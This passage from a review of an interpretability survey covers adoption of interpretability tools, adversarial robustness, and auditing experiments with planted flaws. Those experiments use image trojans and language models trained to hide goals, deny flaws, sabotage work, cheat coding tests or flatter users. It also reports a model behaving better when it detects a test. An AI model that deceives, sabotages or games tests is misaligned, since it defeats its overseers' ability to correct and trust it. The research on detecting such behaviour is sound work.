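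The complaint about toy models is harder to address. Researchers often test methods on networks that read handwritten digits. A network for such an easy task has few practical uses, and engineers can sometimes replace it with a simpler model that needs no special tools to understand. Success on digits may also not extend to harder tasks. The survey's example is capsule networks, in which small groups of neurons each represent a particular feature. They perform impressively on digits and are easier to interpret than convolutional networks, but they had not become competitive on large collections of photographs.

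Researchers have also explained circuits in language models, but this took a lot of work. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a critical essay, discusses a circuit in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, that makes the model choose "Mary" over "John" when completing a sentence. The circuit's discoverers did not explain why those two names were the candidates, and the essay estimates that explaining the full circuit and the method behind it would take a three-hour video. The essay also cites a causal scrubbing study of a model with only two layers, in which the researchers recovered 86% of the model's performance, as measured by its training loss, after refining their hypothesis four times.

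Small models do have advantages. Filan suggested that working on toy problems might teach researchers which kinds of structure make a network understandable, so that they could build larger networks with that structure. Filan also described a theoretical result suggesting that such structure may be necessary. Someone can plant a backdoor in a two-layer network so that finding it is as hard as solving a difficult graph problem, even with access to all the weights. No method can therefore be guaranteed to work quickly on every network.

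Casper was enthusiastic about building more interpretable networks and thought AI safety researchers were neglecting this work. But he didn't think analysing small models by hand would lead to methods for large ones. He thought researchers had succeeded by choosing problems where the right hypothesis was easy to guess, which let them avoid the hard part. He expected rigorous work on large models to need a lot of automation.

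Some of that automation now exists. The method of Bushnaq and colleagues finds a language model's components without anyone proposing them by hand, though the model they took apart was tiny compared with those behind commercial chatbots. Gao and colleagues' sparse models are still far too inefficient to compete with ordinary ones. This premise of the critique still holds fairly well, although researchers now rely less on guesswork than they did in 2022.

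### Whether practitioners use the tools

Räuker and colleagues list several successes of interpretability tools. Researchers had used dissection to find biases in networks and failures in programs that generate images from text. Others had edited facts stored in language models, or used Shapley values to choose neurons to remove in order to reduce bias. These examples show that the tools can help, but most come from research papers and don't show whether engineers elsewhere adopted them. Räuker and colleagues don't count the engineers who use the tools or estimate how many would be enough.

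Casper later compiled a list of work that he thought should interest engineers. He told Filan that it had 21 or 22 papers, most of them by people outside the AI safety community, and that it was subjective and incomplete. He never set out to find every success, so the list can't be used to calculate a success rate for the thousands of interpretability papers.

To avoid choosing papers that suited his argument, Casper also searched the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2021, a large AI conference, for titles containing "interpretability" and found four. One measured how individual training images influence a kind of image-generating network. Another proposed a logical language for asking questions about models and tested how fast it ran on decision trees. A third sped up image transformers by skipping redundant parts of a picture, then presented the remaining parts as an explanation. The fourth trained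 networks to produce cleaner maps of important pixels. He concluded that none evaluated its method in a way an engineer would find very compelling.

Four papers are too few to support a general claim, and none of these is clearly about inner interpretability as the survey defines it. One is about decision trees, which aren't neural networks, two mainly explain inputs, and the fourth explains a model through its training images. The sample shows how researchers evaluate their methods, which is relevant to the complaint about weak testing, but it doesn't show what practitioners use.

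*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* also offers little data on this point. Its author reports never having seen anyone in industry use GradCAM, but concedes that this is an impression and not a real argument. The author also grants that most mechanistic interpretability research was not yet trying to be useful. If so, low adoption is weak evidence that the research can't produce useful tools. The essay's more serious objection is that other methods would probably work better for whatever people want to do with interpretability. For example, the author expects that if a company discovered deception in its language model, it would most likely have done so through ordinary prompting. Answering this objection requires showing that an interpretability tool works better than the simplest alternative for the same task.

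In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of this kind, in which it tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including types of request that did not appear in the training data. Simple probes on a model's raw activations outperformed probes that used features from sparse autoencoders. The team then made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as one tool among several. The result weakened the case for sparse autoencoders, the best-known product of the work on superposition, but not the case for inner interpretability as a whole, because the survey's taxonomy also includes probing.

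That December, the team announced that it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to what it called pragmatic interpretability. Its researchers now choose problems that matter for safety, try simple methods first, and measure progress on concrete tasks. The team, which had done much of the basic research, thus adopted a standard close to the one Räuker and colleagues had proposed.

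Developers had also begun to look inside their models before releasing them. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report published with the model in September 2025, Anthropic described finding internal representations linked to the model recognizing that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed these representations, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Test results can overstate how well a model behaves if it behaves well only when it detects a test. This was a practical use of inner interpretability on a commercial system, and reading the model's answers could not fully replace it. But the people using it were specialists at the company that built the model, so the example does not show that engineers elsewhere had adopted such tools.

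Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic about where this research could lead. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he set the company the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Researchers can judge more directly how close the tools are to that goal through auditing experiments, in which they hide a flaw in a model and ask others to find it.

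## The proposed research directions and what came of them

Of the research directions that Räuker and colleagues propose at the end of their survey, tests with planted flaws have produced the most measurable results so far.

Several of the other directions respond to the authors' complaints about the field. To save experts' time, the authors want computers to propose interpretations and people only to check them. Most researchers study one method at a time, so the authors suggest combining methods, noting that image classification improved in the 2010s through several inventions used together. They also want researchers to debug models already in use, paying particular attention to the disadvantaged groups that faults may hurt most.

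The remaining directions concern what to look for, starting with failures that nobody has thought of. No dataset contains every kind of offensive sentence, but people usually recognize one when they see it, so a method that generates new inputs could turn up failures that a test set misses. Researchers could also find out whether different networks learn similar features. If they do, researchers could learn about many networks by studying one in detail. Räuker and colleagues also call for more reverse engineering, ideally of a whole network into something like readable code, and for ways to detect deception and latent knowledge. For example, a probe on a language model's activations might show that the model contains the information that bats can see, even when it repeats the myth that they are blind.

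Finally, the survey recommends studying how interpretability relates to neighbouring fields, such as network compression and continual learning. It draws the most connections with adversarial robustness.

### Adversarial robustness

A network is robust if small, deliberately chosen changes to its input don't change its answer. Räuker and colleagues describe four links between robustness and interpretability, and some of their evidence comes from methods outside the survey's scope.

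They report that more interpretable networks are more robust. Much of the evidence comes from networks whose training minimizes

error + λ‖∇ₓ error‖²,

where ∇ₓ error is the list of rates at which the error changes as each number in the photograph x changes. Suppose each of the 3,072 numbers in a photograph has a rate of 0.05, up or down. Someone who changes every number by 0.01 in the harmful direction then raises the error by about 3,072 × 0.05 × 0.01, or 1.5. If training makes the rates ten times smaller, the same attack raises the error by only about 0.15. The penalty therefore makes the network harder to fool whether or not anyone understands it better. It may also tidy up the pixel maps that researchers draw from gradients, so robustness and interpretability could rise together without one causing the other.

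Conversely, more robust networks seem to be more interpretable. In one study the survey cites, classifiers trained on adversarial examples scored better on several properties related to interpretability, including how well feature synthesis worked on their neurons. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between existing networks because the researchers changed the training and observed the effect. However, it doesn't show whether the improvement came from robustness itself or from something else about the training.

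Interpretability tools can also help people design adversarial examples. Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas, for example, described neurons as logical combinations of labels and used the descriptions to find combinations of features that fool a classifier. If an attack based on an explanation works, that is more than correlational evidence for the explanation, and it is the kind of evidence the survey rates most highly.

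Lastly, adversarial examples can reveal what a network has learned. Photographs may contain patterns that help predict their labels but that a tiny change to the pixels can reverse. If reversing such a pattern changes the network's answer, the network relies on that pattern. Räuker and colleagues mention these fragile patterns as a possible reason why robust networks are sometimes less accurate, since a network that doesn't use them has less information for predicting the label.

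### Twelve planted flaws in an image classifier

An interpretation is hard to check when nobody knows the right answer. If researchers plant a flaw in a model themselves, they know what it is and can count how often a tool helps someone find it. The survey takes this idea from a 2021 proposal by Hubinger, in which an attacker puts a flaw into a model and an auditor, who sees only the altered model, has to describe the flaw.

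Casper, Hadfield-Menell and other researchers then built such a test, described in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023). They planted 12 trojans in a classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The trigger for four of them was a small picture pasted into the image. For instance, the researchers pasted a clownfish into one in every 3,000 training images and changed the label to "albatross". For another four, the trigger was a visual style, such as wood grain, applied to the whole image. For the last four, it was an ordinary object already in the photograph. The network learned, for example, to label an image containing a fork as a cicada.

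The pasted pictures and styles made the classifier give the wrong answer on 82% to 100% of test images, and the ordinary objects did so on 31% to 43%. The classifier's accuracy on clean images fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

The researchers tested nine feature synthesis methods, seven from earlier work and two of their own. Each method produced ten images per trojan, and 100 people per method used the images to try to pick the trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods together, for 1,000 participants in total. No single method raised average accuracy above 50%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Showing all the images together worked best, but not by a statistically significant margin, so the result only weakly supports the survey's advice to combine tools. None of the methods worked on the style trojans.

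The best methods included three that grew out of research on adversarial attacks. Two use an image generator to produce patches that fool the classifier, and the third looks for natural images that have a similar effect. This fits the survey's view that interpretability and adversarial research have much to offer each other. The results were less encouraging for inner interpretability. Casper and colleagues also generated images for ten neurons inside the network, choosing the neurons whose doubled activation most raised the score of the wrong class. These images helped people less than images generated for the class score itself. The researchers suspect that a network usually recognizes a trigger through several neurons at once, and that single neurons also respond to many irrelevant things.

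They also tested 16 input attribution methods on images that already contained a trigger, an advantage that someone looking for an unknown bug wouldn't have. Even so, most of the methods struggled to locate the trigger better than a simple edge detector did.

It is hard to tell what the 50% ceiling means for real debugging. The test was easier in that participants chose from eight options, a list engineers don't get. But the participants were members of the public who saw only pictures, whereas an engineer could form a hypothesis and test it on the network.

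A competition at the 2024 SaTML conference challenged entrants to beat a score of 49% (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*). One team set a new record with an improved version of a patch generator from the 2023 test. Entrants could also use any method to identify four secret trojans, whose triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Of the five entries, two named all four, two named three, and one named only the spoon.

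*TextCAVs* (2024) describes one of the two entries that found all four, and its method does look inside the network. It uses a separate model that links text and images to turn a word such as "carrot" into a direction v in the latent space of one of the classifier's layers. If g is the gradient of the "drum" score with respect to that layer's activations, the product v · g estimates how strongly the score would rise if the activations moved toward "carrot". The method compares the result with the same calculation on a normal classifier. In an invented example, "carrot" might score 0.9 in the altered network and 0.1 in the normal one, while "drumstick" scores 0.9 in both. The difference of 0.8 for "carrot" suggests that it is the trigger.

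That comparison requires a clean network, which engineers looking for an accidental fault often won't have, though they can still use the method to test words they suspect. Even after the competition, Casper and colleagues considered style trojans unsolved.

### Language models with hidden behaviours

Anthropic applied the idea to language models in 2025. Its researchers trained a model with the hidden objective of getting high scores from the systems that grade answers during training, and challenged four teams to discover the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded.

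People can't play this game again once they know the answer, so Anthropic later gave it to AI agents. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent working alone found the objective in 13% of attempts. The agents tended to fixate on early guesses. When the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled the findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were crucial to success. However, the researchers had developed the agents on the same game, so these rates may overstate the agents' ability, and a test with a single hidden objective can't show which tools work in general.

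Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a much larger set of test models. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, to each show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They instilled each behaviour in two ways, using either conversations that demonstrated it or made-up documents that described it. They also trained the models in two ways not to admit the behaviour when asked. One method only showed the model good answers, and the tougher one also penalized admissions. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

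An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a run as successful if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tools also worked without examining the model's internals. In one, a helper model wrote varied prompts, which the test model continued as plain text instead of as a chat, and the success rate rose to 58.0%. The rate was 53.2% when the helper got the model to write the user's side of conversations, and 51.6% when it supplied the first words of the model's answers.

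Internal tools, which included sparse autoencoders, activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) and steering (adding a vector to a model's activations while it writes), did worse. Among models trained with the milder method, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on those trained on documents, but made little difference on those trained on conversations. On models trained with the tougher method, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

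A tool can make the agent do worse if the agent spends its time on false leads. Steering meant to make the models more honest led them to admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. In other cases, the agent failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the specific tests. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of such problems, but the agent asked only generic questions about coding.

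Internal tools sometimes helped. With chat alone, the agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. It found the bias in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with activation oracles, but in 15 with each of two of the outside tools.

Better engineering may change the ranking. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that, on the models trained on documents, a new version of honesty steering found the hidden behaviour in about 83% to 91% of runs, compared with about 42% to 44% without steering. This suggests that the earlier failure had a lot to do with how the researchers built the tool. Still, these models were the easier kind to audit, and plain text completion had already reached 87% and 83% on them.

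When a model doesn't hide its flaw, examining its behaviour may be enough. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who didn't know which models were which classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but this got lost among the other conversations. Räuker and colleagues had hoped that people would only have to check what computers found, and in this audit the human check was needed to identify the other two saboteurs.

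### Whether planted flaws are too easy to find

All these tests rely on planted flaws, which may differ from natural ones. Casper and colleagues acknowledged this in 2023, noting that trojans tend to create an unusually strong association between trigger and response.

For language models, there is now direct evidence. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that other researchers or they themselves had trained on a narrow topic. They ran each model and its original on the beginnings of 10,000 unrelated texts and computed the average difference in activations,

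δ = average of (activations after training − activations before training).

They then scaled δ and added it to the trained model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on false facts about baking began to write about methods for baking cakes. An AI agent that had this kind of information and could ask five questions identified the general topic of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without the information identified it for 39%, even though it could ask 50 questions.

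Minder and colleagues think this happens because every training example shares a topic, so a model can reduce its error by representing that topic all the time. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace. In some models it also weakened the planted belief, which makes the result harder to interpret, since a weaker belief should be harder to find anyway.

To address this problem, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in 61 small language models using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that the models showed each quirk about equally often. Tools that examine a model's internals still found the quirk far more easily in some models than in others. It was often harder to find when they had built it into a normal stage of training instead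 of adding it afterwards, and generally much harder to find in models that had learned it by training on another model's answers.

So a tool's score depends heavily on how researchers made the test model, and they have rarely checked whether their test models are realistic. *How to train your model organism* (2026) compares what earlier papers measured. Those papers consistently reported how often the planted behaviour appeared, but almost none examined whether the model's activations still looked natural.

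The alternative is to test tools on behaviour that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, searched models' responses to real users' prompts for surprising behaviour and ran experiments to find the cause. In one case, the language model Gemma-3-27B was explaining a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). It wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but only once in 30 when the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", so the original names had caused the mistake.

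They then asked an AI agent to predict whether a given change to a prompt would change the behaviour. The agent saw the conversation, and in some runs it could also use activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. None of these tools improved the agent's predictions with any of the two target models and three agent models tested, although all three kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests with planted flaws. The tools usually detected both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one caused the other.

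This is the most direct evidence that success with planted flaws may not carry over to natural ones, but it has limits. Karvonen and colleagues let the agent read activations but not change them, which ruled out steering. The task was to predict the effect of an edit, which anyone with access to the model can measure by making the edit. Finding a model's hidden goal is a different problem. Anthropic's researchers had also found representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to recognizing tests, which nobody had planted, and had learned something important by suppressing them.

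### The warning about capabilities

Räuker and colleagues want the field to prioritize safety, partly because a better basic understanding of models could speed up the development of risky capabilities. Interpretability may also be a by-product of general ability, as when a language model can explain its reasoning only because it is highly capable.

"Toward Transparent AI" also calls for methods that reduce accuracy and convenience only slightly and need little extra computing power. Otherwise, developers may choose systems that perform better but are harder to understand. The sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues illustrate the problem because they require an enormous amount of computation.

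This advice is in some tension with the call for tools that engineers will adopt. Engineers mostly want such tools to fix faults, and fixing them often makes a model more capable. A tool that explained why Gemma misread randomNum would help Gemma's developers build a better programming assistant. Looking for hidden sabotage seems safer, because removing it doesn't obviously make a model better at anything else. But a company that trusts its audits may release powerful models sooner.

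The survey's position allows some gain in capabilities, provided that oversight improves more. Benchmarks with planted flaws can't show whether a tool meets this condition, because they measure how well it finds flaws, not what else developers could do with it.
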